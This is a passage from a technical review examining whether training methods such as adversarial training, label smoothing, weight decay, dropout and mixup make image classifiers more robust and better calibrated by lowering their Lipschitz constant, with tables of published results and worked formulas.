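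They compared ordinary and adversarial training with three alternatives. The gradient penalty adds the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient to the loss. The linearity penalty grows as the loss departs from a straight line within the ball. TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, adds to the ordinary loss $\beta$ times the largest difference between the predictions at the original and the altered image. The CIFAR-10 experiments use 40-layer wide residual networks and $r=0.031$. The Restricted ImageNet experiments use a ResNet50 and $r=0.005$ on a nine-class subset of ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under ten-step PGD at the same radius.

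| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 local constant | Restricted ImageNet robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet local constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.71 | 7.9% | 32,229 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.53 | 62.1% | 887 |
| Linearity penalty | 91.4% | 22.1% | 94.68 | 52.6% | 4,796 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.23 | 82.3% | 288 |
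| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.01 | 79.9% | 2,145 |
| TRADES, $\beta=3$ | 85.6% | 46.6% | 22.42 | 82.3% | 397 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.05 | 82.1% | 201 |

Adversarial training lowered the local Lipschitz constant on every dataset that Yang and colleagues tried. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it fell from 149.82 to 16.51. On MNIST, it fell from 67.25 to 8.84 in a small convolutional network and from 23.06 to 6.09 in a larger one. None of these networks used weight decay, so a typical network, which does use it, might have a lower constant before adversarial training.

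Part of the decrease on CIFAR-10 probably comes from smaller logits. A local constant of 26.23 lets the logits move by a total of about 0.81 within a radius of 0.031. The attack flipped the prediction for about 40% of the test images, which requires the total movement to be at least as large as the margin. If the search found the true maxima, the margins of those images averaged at most about 2. But rescaling the logits can't raise robust accuracy from 0 to 43.5%, so adversarial training must also have increased the ratio of margin to local constant for many images.

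Training with a gradient penalty directly tests how much the first-order formula explains, although the penalty uses the squared L2 norm instead of the L1 norm. On CIFAR-10, it nearly matched adversarial training's local constant but had half the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with $\beta=1$ had a local constant 7.4 times that of adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was only 2.4 points lower. A low average local constant is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for high robust accuracy.

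Adversarial training also smooths the network more around training images than around new ones. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 93.5% on the training set and 43.5% on the test set. To see whether dropout would narrow this gap, Yang and colleagues added it at a rate of 0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Their comparison included robust self-training, which trains on the sum of the losses on the original and altered images.

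| Training | SVHN constant, without dropout | SVHN constant, with dropout | CIFAR-10 constant, without dropout | CIFAR-10 constant, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 149.82 | 152.38 | 425.71 | 384.48 |
| Adversarial | 16.51 | 11.68 | 26.23 | 31.59 |
| Robust self-training | 23.17 | 17.59 | 23.80 | 34.45 |
| TRADES, $\beta=3$ | 10.15 | 4.99 | 22.42 | 14.69 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 5.20 | 3.30 | 13.05 | 8.13 |

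Dropout narrowed the gap between training and test robust accuracy for all four robust methods on both datasets. Yang and colleagues also write that dropout lowers the local Lipschitz constant for all methods, but in their CIFAR-10 results it raised the constant by 20% with adversarial training and by 45% with robust self-training. Dropout helped TRADES with $\beta=6$ the most on CIFAR-10, lowering the constant by 38% and raising robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%.

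The smaller differences may be due to chance, because every value comes from a single run. The paper gives two constants for adversarial training on SVHN without dropout, 16.51 and 13.03, each with a different accuracy on unaltered images, so the constants probably come from different networks. They differ by more than the 20% rise on CIFAR-10.

### Away from the images

Flattening the network around images can force it to be steeper between them, like the step function in the mixup example. If the output must rise by 1 between images at the numbers 0 and 1 but stay constant within 0.4 of each, its slope has to reach at least 5, compared with 1 for a straight line. A small ReLU network can compute the steeper function as

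$$5\,\text{relu}(x-0.4)-5\,\text{relu}(x-0.6) .$$

Its spectral-norm product is 10, compared with 2 for the earlier ReLU block that computes $f(x)=x$. The global constant also rises fivefold, but the local constant around the images falls from 1 to 0.

This effect needn't be large at the usual radius for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found that the two closest training images of different classes are 0.212 apart in L∞. If the network keeps a given margin throughout a ball of radius 0.031 around each image, its output must change over the remaining distance of 0.150, which raises the minimum slope by 41%. A modest reduction in the margins would offset this increase.

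Robustness doesn't require a sharp transition either. Yang and colleagues construct a classifier that scores each class by the distance to its nearest example. If different classes are at least $2\rho$ apart, dividing the distances by $\rho$ gives a margin of at least 2 at every example, and no input change smaller than $\rho$ can alter the prediction. They use a bound of $1/\rho$ on each score's local Lipschitz constant, but the bound also holds globally, because the distance to a fixed set can't change faster than the input moves. For the CIFAR-10 training images, $\rho$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual attack radius. The construction proves that such a function exists but doesn't show that adversarial training finds it.

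Roth and colleagues looked for effects far from the data by adding noise to an input and counting how many ReLUs kept their state. Adversarial training made the ReLUs more stable around test images but had no effect around random inputs. This supports the view that adversarial training acts locally, although a stable pattern of ReLUs doesn't by itself imply a small slope.

There is less evidence about the spectral-norm product. Luo and colleagues tracked it under FGSM training in their five-method experiment, but they didn't rank the curves, so it is unclear whether it ended lower than after ordinary training. In *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, Araujo (2021) instead added a penalty on the layers' norms to adversarial training. The penalty uses an upper bound on the norm of the full convolution, derived from the Fourier transform of its kernel. For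 a single filter, the bound is the largest magnitude of that transform, which gives the correct value of 1 for the 3 by 3 averaging filter.

Araujo compared the distributions of Jacobian norms over the CIFAR-10 test set in a wide residual network trained with different schemes. Unlike an average, a distribution would show whether a penalty lowers the norms for most images or only the few largest norms. Araujo reports that the penalty made the network significantly more robust than adversarial training alone. This suggests that adversarial training alone had left the layer norms higher than was useful, but it doesn't show whether adversarial training had raised or lowered them.

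Adversarial training therefore does not guarantee a small global Lipschitz constant. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) lists the lack of formal guarantees as a weakness of adversarial training, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes methods that control the Lipschitz constant as a separate line of work.

### When single-step training fails

Training with FGSM takes less computation than training with PGD because it needs only one extra gradient per image, compared with ten for ten-step PGD. But FGSM training can suddenly fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under FGSM attacks remains high while accuracy under PGD attacks collapses, sometimes to almost zero within a single epoch.

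FGSM evaluates the loss at only one altered image, at the end of its step. Suppose a network has a margin of 2 at the original image, −2 halfway along the step and 2 again at the end. Its FGSM loss is the same as if the margin had stayed at 2 throughout. With $r=8/255$, the margin falls by 4 over an L∞ distance of 4/255, so the local Lipschitz constant of the logit difference is at least 255, whereas it would be 0 if the margin were constant. PGD takes smaller steps and can find the error in the middle.

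A linear classifier can't fail in this way, because its margin changes steadily along the step. FGSM is a good substitute for PGD when the network is nearly linear within the ball, but FGSM training doesn't enforce that condition. Roth and colleagues add that a single step corresponds to one round of the power method, which usually isn't enough to find the direction that the Jacobian stretches most. Galloway and colleagues describe a related result by Tramèr and colleagues on ImageNet. Adversarial training often led to a form of gradient masking in which the network learned to make the attack produce easily classified examples.

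Measuring Jacobians only at the original images could miss this failure. Searching the whole ball, as Yang and colleagues did, is more likely to detect it. The spectral-norm product wouldn't distinguish this steepness from steepness elsewhere. Luo and colleagues trained with FGSM and didn't test the network with PGD, so their curves may come from a network that was smooth around its images or from one that had lost this smoothness.

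## Do the Lipschitz changes explain robustness to adversarial inputs?

The evidence that a smoother network explains at least part of the robustness is strongest for adversarial training. Robustness depends on the local Lipschitz constant around the images, relative to the margin. Networks trained with heavy label smoothing can look more robust than adversarially trained ones under common attacks, but stronger attacks find misclassified inputs close to almost every image. The evidence for weight decay, dropout and mixup is weaker because most measurements of their Lipschitz constants don't include margins.

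### What an explanation requires

Suppose that a training method lowers a network's Lipschitz constant and also makes the network harder to attack. The lower constant explains the robustness only if:

- the constant falls by a larger factor than the margins, so that $M/L$ rises;
- lowering the constant in some other way, such as with a direct penalty, gives a similar gain;
- the gain disappears when $M/L$ stays the same.

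The last condition would be easiest to check image by image. If it holds, an attack of a given size should succeed about equally often on images with the same $M/L$, whether the network was trained ordinarily or adversarially.

The constant also has to be measured in the same norm as the attack, which for images is typically L∞, as *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* notes. If a two-class network were exactly linear within reach of the attack, the margin divided by the slope of the logit difference would equal the distance to the decision boundary, and the last condition would hold. Real networks are not linear, so this ratio, measured at the image, can overstate or understate that distance.

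### Margins and slopes in adversarial training

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, measured margins and slopes separately. They replace the network near an image with its linear approximation. To move the image from its correct class $y$ to another class $i$, an L∞ attack then needs a size of

$$r_i = \frac{z_y - z_i}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_i\|_1} .$$

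The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is the slope of that gap. The slope depends on the size of the two logits' gradients and on how similar they are. In a two-pixel image, gradients of (3, 0) and (−2, 0) give a slope of 5. Gradients of (3, 0) and (2, 0) give a slope of only 1, because any change that lowers the correct logit also lowers the other.

Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training narrowed the logit gap on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 but reduced the slope much more, so the ratio of gap to slope rose. They attribute the narrower gap to cross-entropy, which favours less confident predictions when the network often misclassifies the altered images. Their results, given as plots, meet the requirement that $M/L$ rises, at least for slopes measured at the images themselves.

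They also used the formula to predict accuracy under attack by counting the test images for which $r_i$ exceeds the attack's radius. The table compares these predictions with the measured accuracy for two versions of the attack, one that raises the cross-entropy and one that works on the logits directly.

| Network | L∞ radius | Predicted | Attack on cross-entropy | Attack on logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
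| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 55.0% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 56.7% | 95.3% | 95.4% |

The prediction for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is within about one percentage point of the measured accuracy. If the predictions were as accurate for individual images, $M/L$ would explain nearly all of the network's resistance to this attack. But the table compares only totals, and errors on individual images could cancel.

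The measured CIFAR-10 figures are also for a single-step attack. Under 20-step PGD, the same network's accuracy was 45.8%, nine points below the prediction. The formula uses only the slope at the original image, but PGD can find steeper places nearby. On MNIST the prediction is far too low, probably because a radius of 0.3 is too large for a linear approximation.

### Label smoothing under weak and strong attacks

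Label smoothing reduces Jacobian norms, so it can test the role of the margin. Shafahi and colleagues found on MNIST that smoothing alone reduced the slope of the logit gap, but the gap shrank so much that the ratio of gap to slope fell slightly. With smoothing strengths of 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95, the networks had 0.00% accuracy under 40-step PGD at an L∞ radius of 0.3. The explanation predicts this lack of robustness, because the function became smoother but the ratio did not improve.

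Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They start from the same linear argument, but their formula has 1 in the numerator where the logit gap should be. Any reduction in the slope therefore looks like a gain in robustness, even if the gap shrinks by the same factor.

Their experiments do show higher accuracy under some attacks. They attacked LeNet networks trained on MNIST with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps. At an L∞ radius of 0.2, an ordinary network kept 11.4% accuracy and one with a smoothing strength of 0.005 kept 81.7%. Doubling the radius to 0.4 lowered the smoothed network's accuracy only to 81.5%, while an adversarially trained network fell from 94.0% to 49.8%.

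A radius of 0.4 is close to 0.5, at which an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey. Even a robust network's accuracy should fall steeply as the radius approaches 0.5, so the nearly constant accuracy suggests that BIM got stuck. Two other attacks support this. DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary of a linear approximation, left the smoothed network with 3.5% accuracy and the ordinary one with 5.0%. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, left the smoothed network with 2.2% and the ordinary one with 2.6%. Neither attack had a fixed size limit, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for BIM.

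On CIFAR-10, stronger label smoothing raised a ResNet18's accuracy under the CW attack from 1.5% to 15.9%. Goibert and Dohmatob acknowledge in a footnote that they ran too few iterations of that attack and that more would have broken the model.

*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* has the clearest comparison of weak and strong attacks. Fu and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a smoothing strength of 0.9, chosen because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD. All the attacks in the table have an L∞ radius of 8/255.

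| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| FGSM | 67.2% | 56.9% | 64.9% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% | 55.1% |
| MultiTargeted | 25.0% | 50.3% | 52.6% |
| APGD-CE | 6.9% | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| ODI | 0.2% | 49.1% | 52.7% |

MultiTargeted restarts PGD 18 times, targeting a different wrong class each time. ODI restarts it 20 times from points chosen to produce varied logits. APGD-CE takes 100 steps and adjusts the step size during the attack. It is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard strong test that counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Fu and colleagues label the APGD-CE column "AA", but the full AutoAttack could only have lowered the 6.9%.

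The FGSM and PGD results, in which label smoothing beats both forms of adversarial training, may overstate its robustness. The smoothed network was more accurate under 20 steps of PGD than under the single step of FGSM, although a better search should find more errors. This suggests that the gradients were a poor guide for the attack. The success of the CW attack on the smoothed network also depended heavily on the starting point. At an L2 radius of 140/255, the network kept 37.8% accuracy when the search began at the original image and 8.5% when it began at a black one. The adversarially trained network kept 43.1% and 42.1% from the same two starting points.

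A transfer test does not use the smoothed network's gradients. Fu and colleagues used PGD to make adversarial examples against an ordinary network, then tested the other networks on them. The smoothed network classified 8.2% of them correctly, compared with 85.2% for adversarial training. They report 88.6% for TRADES, which is higher than its 84.9% on unaltered images, so those two figures may come from different sets of images. Even so, a discrepancy of that size is too small to explain the difference between 8% and 85%.

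The slope alone reveals little about robustness. With a smoothing strength of 0.9 and ten classes, the target margin is $\ln(0.19/0.09)$, or about 0.75. The logits ranged from about −0.08 to 0.7, compared with −5 to 15 without smoothing. If an attack can remove a margin of 0.75 within an L∞ distance of 8/255, the local Lipschitz constant of the logit difference is at least $0.75/0.0314$, or about 24. Despite its much smaller logits, the network was still steep enough for ODI to find an error near almost every image.

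These results are strong evidence of gradient masking at a smoothing strength of 0.9. They are weaker evidence about the usual strength of 0.1, because even the apparent defence against PGD became substantial only above 0.3.

### When noise makes smoothing more useful

Label smoothing can contribute to real robustness when combined with other methods. Shafahi and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to MNIST images during training. Under the 40-step PGD attack, a network trained with noise alone (standard deviation 0.5) had 11.8% accuracy, and one trained with the same noise and label smoothing of strength 0.2 had 76.8%. Adversarial training gave 93.2%.

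Adding noise alone mainly widened the logit gap. Adding label smoothing as well made the gradients of different logits smaller and more alike, so the slope fell much further. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that noise spreads the effect of smoothing to inputs just outside the set of realistic images, where adversarial examples lie. These results are good evidence that a higher ratio of margin to slope makes networks more robust, whether or not training uses adversarial examples.

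The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-10. A wide residual network with noise and a smoothing strength of 0.95 kept 53.9% accuracy when 20-step PGD attacked the cross-entropy, but only 40.7% when it attacked the logits. The adversarially trained network kept 45.8% under the cross-entropy attack and 46.9% under the logit attack. The smoothed network's 13-point drop suggests that its cross-entropy gradients were partly misleading.

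Shafahi and colleagues also tried logit squeezing, which penalises large logits directly. Combined with noise, it gave 52.3% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 40.9% under 1,000. The method kept much of its gain under the longer attack, but the result contradicts the claim that it is more robust than adversarial training.

Label smoothing can also inflate the measured robustness of adversarially trained networks. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes a deliberate example, Mask-AT, which combines single-step adversarial training with a larger random initial perturbation and label smoothing. This combination masks the gradients and raises measured robustness. The robust accuracy of a network trained with both methods therefore needs to be measured with an attack that can overcome masking. The paper also cites earlier work in which moderate smoothing helped adversarial training and excessive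 smoothing hurt it.

### Penalising the Jacobian directly

If a smaller local constant produces robustness, penalising the Jacobian should work without adversarial examples. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, tested this by adding

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|J(x)\|_F^2$$

to the loss, averaged over each batch. This penalises the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass for each class, which would be too slow with a thousand classes. Hoffman and colleagues instead draw a random unit vector $v$ with one entry per logit and use

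$$\|J(x)\|_F^2 = K\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|v^\top J(x)\|_2^2\big] .$$

One backward pass computes $v^\top J(x)$, so a single random vector $v$ per image gives an estimate of the penalty that is correct on average. On MNIST, training with this estimate took only about 1.3 times as much computation as ordinary SGD and produced networks almost identical to those trained with the exact penalty.

The experiment also compares weight decay ($5\times10^{-4}$) and dropout (rate 0.5) on the same small convolutional network, a modern version of LeNet. Each value in the table is an average over five runs.

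| Training | Test accuracy | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 |

Weight decay lowered the Frobenius norm by a factor of seven, and dropout lowered it by about a third. With ten logits, the Frobenius norm is between 1 and $\sqrt{10}$ times the spectral norm. The average spectral norm must therefore have at least halved under weight decay, but the decrease under dropout is too small to show that the average spectral norm fell at all.

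Hoffman and colleagues conclude from the penalised network's low Jacobian norm and unchanged accuracy that its decision boundaries moved further from the images. This doesn't follow, because shrinking all the logits would also lower the norm without changing accuracy or moving the boundaries. Their plots of the decision regions on planes through test images are better evidence. In these plots, the Jacobian penalty pushed the boundaries outwards. Weight decay lowered the norm sevenfold and made the boundaries less rugged, but did not necessarily enlarge the regions.

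If the distances to the boundary hardly changed under weight decay, most of the fall in the norm came with a similar fall in the margins. A few planes are not enough to establish this for the whole test set. Abuduweili and Liu's gain in certified accuracy also suggests that weight decay can do more than shrink the logits, although they measured it in fully connected networks.

Hoffman and colleagues also tested robustness to PGD attacks, with steps of 1/255 up to an L∞ limit of 32/255, and to CW attacks. In both tests, the network with the Jacobian penalty was more robust than one with FGSM adversarial training, and combining the two helped further. But they trained the FGSM network on changes of at most 0.01 and attacked it with changes of up to 0.125. The comparison supports the claim that a smaller Jacobian improves robustness, but it does not show that the penalty matches adversarial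 training at the same radius.

All the networks in these attack tests, including the baseline, used both weight decay and dropout, so the tests can't show what either method contributes alone. For mixup, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found smaller gradients at points between training images but did not report margins, so it remains open whether mixup improves $M/L$.

Results from other studies are mixed on whether directly penalizing a network's sensitivity to its input can replace adversarial training. Roth and colleagues' penalty on the Jacobian made a CIFAR-10 network about as robust as adversarial training did. Yang and colleagues penalized the gradient of the loss instead and got only half the robust accuracy of adversarial training. That gradient can shrink just because the network becomes more confident.

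Penalties on individual layers improve robustness less. Hoffman and colleagues cite earlier claims that penalising each layer's Jacobian reduces accuracy and improves robustness only marginally. Roth and colleagues penalised the layers' spectral norms, which also had little effect near the images. Other ways of lowering the constant therefore improve robustness when they reduce the local slope of the whole network, but not reliably when they reduce only the layer norms.

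### Networks that cannot exceed a constant of 1

Some networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by design. In their review, Luo and colleagues describe several ways to build layers for them from orthogonal matrices. The Cayley transform takes a matrix $B$ with $B^\top=-B$ and computes

$$\big(I+\tfrac12B\big)\big(I-\tfrac12B\big)^{-1} ,$$

which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, let the off-diagonal entries of $B$ be $-b$ and $b$. The result is a rotation by $2\arctan(b/2)$, so $b=2$ gives 90 degrees. Training can change $b$ freely without changing any length that the layer produces.

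Björck orthogonalisation starts from an ordinary matrix and moves it towards the nearest orthogonal one. Its simplest version repeatedly replaces $W$ with

$$W\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W^\top W)\big) ,$$

which changes each singular value $s$ to $1.5s-0.5s^3$. A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two.

ReLU never increases distances, so a chain of layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, with ReLUs between them, also has a constant of at most 1. Every correctly classified image then has a certified L2 radius of at least $M/\sqrt2$, where $M$ is its logit margin, and computing this radius requires no attack or estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant $L$. Two networks with the same constant can still have very different certified robustness if their margins differ.

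The temperature of the loss influences which margins these networks learn. Suppose that there are two classes and that training multiplies the logits by $c$ before computing the cross-entropy. This is the same as using a temperature of $1/c$. An image with margin $m$ then has the loss $\ln(1+e^{-cm})$, and its pull towards a wider margin is

$$\frac{c}{1+e^{cm}} .$$

A correctly classified image with a margin of $m$ influences training $e^{-cm}$ times as strongly as an image misclassified by the same amount. For $m=0.5$ and $c=1$, this factor is 0.61, so training keeps widening the margins of images that are already correct, even if some others stay misclassified. With $c=20$, the factor is about 1/22,000, and training concentrates almost entirely on the misclassified images. Raising $c$ therefore favours accuracy over robustness, without changing the limit of 1 on the Lipschitz constant.

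An ordinary network can cancel the effect of the temperature $c$ by rescaling its last layer. A network with a fixed limit on its Lipschitz constant cannot enlarge its logits this way, so the temperature has a lasting effect. These networks are the clearest evidence that the Lipschitz constant alone does not explain robustness, but they fully support the role of the ratio $M/L$.

### Do loose bounds count against the explanation?

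Upper bounds on the global Lipschitz constant are often too large to certify meaningful robustness for an ordinary deep network. Khromov and Singh's ResNet50 had a spectral-norm product of around $10^{27}$ before training. With that bound, a margin of 10 would certify a radius smaller than $10^{-26}$. The network could still be robust, because the bound may be far above the true constant.

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, prove that the problem can't always be solved by choosing better weights. The function $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as

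$$|x| = \text{relu}(x)+\text{relu}(-x) .$$

In L∞, the first layer has norm 1 and the second has norm 2, so their product is 2. Huster and colleagues show that no ReLU network can compute $|x|$ with a smaller product of L∞ norms.

The proof uses a quantity called intrinsic variability. Along a line through the input space, it is the total amount by which the slope changes, plus the absolute value of the slope at each end. For a straight line with slope 1, it is $0+1+1=2$. A ReLU never increases it, and a linear layer multiplies it by at most the layer's L∞ norm. If the product of a network's layer norms is $k$, its intrinsic variability is therefore at most $2k$. The slope of $|x|$ changes from −1 to 1 and has absolute value 1 at both ends, so its intrinsic variability is $2+1+1=4$, and a network that computes $|x|$ must have a $k$ of at least 2.

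The smallest possible product grows as the function bends more often. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and $n$ corners has an intrinsic variability of $2n+2$, so its product must be at least $n+1$. With nine corners, the product is at least 10, although the true Lipschitz constant is still 1. A network with a strict limit on the product may therefore be unable to learn a function that bends as much as the data require.

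Huster and colleagues extend the limit to L2 by arguing that a matrix's L2 norm is never larger than its L∞ norm. That isn't true in general. For example, a column of two ones has an L2 norm of 1.41 and an L∞ norm of 1. But the limit does hold in L2 for $|x|$ and a single hidden layer. The slopes at the two ends require the absolute values of the products of incoming and outgoing weights to add up to at least 2, and the product of the two layers' L2 norms can't be smaller than that sum.

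Huster and colleagues penalised the product of the norms in a two-layer MNIST network with 500 hidden units. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified region, but stronger penalties reduced accuracy and eventually stopped helping. The same happened on the training images, which suggests that the penalty kept the networks from fitting the data well enough. Adding layers helped only slightly.

These failures are evidence against bounds computed from layer norms, but not against a small true Lipschitz constant. Like Yang and colleagues, Huster and colleagues construct a classifier from the distances to stored examples. If examples of different classes are more than $c$ apart, the classifier has a Lipschitz constant of $2/c$ and classifies the stored examples correctly under any change smaller than $c/2$. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 0.392 away in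 L∞. A function with a small constant can therefore classify these images correctly under changes of up to 0.196, or about 50/255. The guarantee covers only stored images, and Huster and colleagues expect the classifier to do poorly on new ones.

Better bounds close part of the gap between the product of the layers' norms and the true Lipschitz constant. For two layers, a method that Huster and colleagues call paired-layer bounding takes the largest norm of the combined matrix over every on/off combination of the hidden units. It gives the correct value of 1 for $|x|$. It still gives 2 for the earlier block that computes $f(x)=x$ as $\text{relu}(x)-\text{relu}(-x)$, because it includes the impossible case in which both units are on. In Huster and colleagues' MNIST experiments, penalising the paired-layer bound gave stronger certificates than penalising the product.

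*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) develops another improved bound, LipLT, and uses it during training to increase the distance to the decision boundary. According to the paper, its certificates are still conservative because they use global constants.

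## Do the Lipschitz changes explain calibration?

Shrinking an overconfident network's logits lowers both its confidence and its Lipschitz constant, so calibration can improve as the constant falls without any gain in robustness. Logit size seems to account for most of the calibration gains researchers have measured for the five methods, but not all, because some methods also change which images receive the highest confidence.

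### One number can change the ECE

Lowering a network's Lipschitz constant can improve or worsen its calibration. Suppose a two-class network gives the class it predicts a logit of 4 and the other class a logit of 0 on every image, and 88% of its predictions are right. Its confidence is 0.98, so its ECE is 0.10. Dividing all the logits by 2 halves the Lipschitz constant without changing any prediction. It also lowers the confidence to 0.88 and the ECE almost to zero. Dividing by 2 again halves the constant again, but the confidence falls to 0.73 and the network is now underconfident by 15 percentage points.

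Temperature scaling looks for the best divisor. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, choose the temperature $T$ that minimises the cross-entropy on held-out images. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

$$\frac1n\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \frac1n\sum_i\sum_k p_i(k)\,z_{i,k} ,$$

where softmax computes the probabilities $p_i$ from the divided logits $z_i/T$. The left side is the average logit of the correct class, and the right side is what that average would be if the stated probabilities were true. In the example, the left side is $0.88\times4$ and the right side is $4p$, so the best temperature gives a confidence of 0.88.

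Guo and colleagues measured the ECE with 15 bins. Temperature scaling lowered it from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, from 4.6% to 0.8% for the same architecture on CIFAR-10, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They also fitted a separate factor for each class, but the factors were nearly equal. Most of the measured calibration error in these networks therefore came from the overall scale of the logits.

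The overconfidence arises because widening the margins always lowers the cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues saw the test loss get worse late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was becoming overconfident even as its classifications improved.

### What the five methods do to the ECE

Guo and colleagues trained 110-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100 with different strengths of weight decay. The expected calibration error (ECE) kept falling well past the strength that gave the best accuracy, then rose slightly at the top of the range. They report this only in a plot. Khromov and Singh found that the largest Jacobian norm over sampled inputs also fell with stronger decay, but in a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10. Both results are consistent with weight decay shrinking the logits, but because they come from different networks, they can't show whether the ECE followed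 the Lipschitz constant within one network.

For label smoothing, Müller and colleagues compared the method directly with temperature scaling:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Ordinary, temperature-scaled | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 2.1% ($T=1.9$) | 2.4% ($\varepsilon=0.05$) |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | 7.1% | 2.2% ($T=1.4$) | 3.5% ($\varepsilon=0.1$) |

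On CIFAR-100, dividing the logits by 1.9 reduced the ECE slightly more than label smoothing did, without otherwise changing the network's function.

Label smoothing can also turn an overconfident network into an underconfident one. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with each method, without temperature scaling. With label smoothing, the ECE rose from 4.7% to 6.0%, while accuracy stayed at about 93%. Average confidence fell from 97.7%, which was above the accuracy, to 88.3%, which was below it. The finite logit gap corresponds to a fixed target confidence, which is well calibrated only if it matches the network's accuracy.

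Mixup has a similar effect. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (*On Mixup Training*, 2019) tested VGG-16 and ResNet networks on several small datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two larger networks on ImageNet. Mixup lowered the ECE. The best values of $\alpha$ were between 0.2 and 0.4, and larger values raised the ECE again by making the networks underconfident. When they blended the images but gave each blend the whole label of the nearer image, they didn't get the same improvement, so the softened labels must be important to the benefit.

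*Pushing Boundaries (2024)* offers a geometric explanation. A blend's target depends on its mixing weight, so a network can learn to be less confident about images that lie between classes. Unlike a change of scale, this would lower confidence more for some images than for others.

The evidence on adversarial training conflicts. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared many robust and non-robust models and found that the robust ones tended to be less overconfident. In the experiment by Chiron and colleagues, however, PGD adversarial training raised the ECE from 4.7% to 7.7%. Average confidence fell from 97.7% to 94.6%, but accuracy fell further, from 93.0% to 87.0%, so the network became more overconfident even though its confidence dropped. Adversarial training greatly lowers the local Lipschitz constant on CIFAR-10, so this result is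 a counterexample to the idea that a smoother network is automatically better calibrated.

If dropout is switched off at test time, it can affect calibration only through the weights it produced during training. If it is left on, one can run each image through the network many times and average the probabilities. When half the runs give a margin of 2 and half a margin of 6, the average probability is 0.94, compared with 0.98 for a single run at the average margin of 4. Averaging thus lowers the confidence without changing the weights or the complete network's Lipschitz constant. Guo and colleagues mention this use of dropout but don't include it in their comparison of calibration methods. Chiron and colleagues' comparison has no dropout network either, so neither study shows how much dropout changes the ECE, whether it is on or off at test time.

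### A model in which mixup only rescales

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, analyse a linear classifier simple enough to calculate what mixup does. There are two equally common classes with labels $y=\pm1$. The inputs have $p$ dimensions and follow a normal distribution around $y\theta$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The classifier estimates $\theta$ from $n$ training examples,

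$$\hat\theta = \frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i ,$$

and uses $2\hat\theta^\top x/\sigma^2$ as the difference between its two logits. Mixup replaces each product $y_ix_i$ with the product of a blended label and a blended input. Multiplying this out and averaging over all pairs gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{mix}} \approx \mathbb{E}\big[t^2+(1-t)^2\big]\,\hat\theta ,$$

because the mixed terms nearly cancel when the classes are balanced. With $\alpha=1$, the factor is 2/3. In this model, mixup is therefore almost exactly temperature scaling with $T=1.5$. It lowers the Lipschitz constant by a third and leaves $M/L$ unchanged.

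Whether the smaller scale is better depends on the amount of data. The estimate $\hat\theta$ contains noise, which makes it longer without making it more informative. In high dimensions, the factor that would calibrate the classifier is about

$$\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\|\theta\|^2+\sigma^2p/n} .$$

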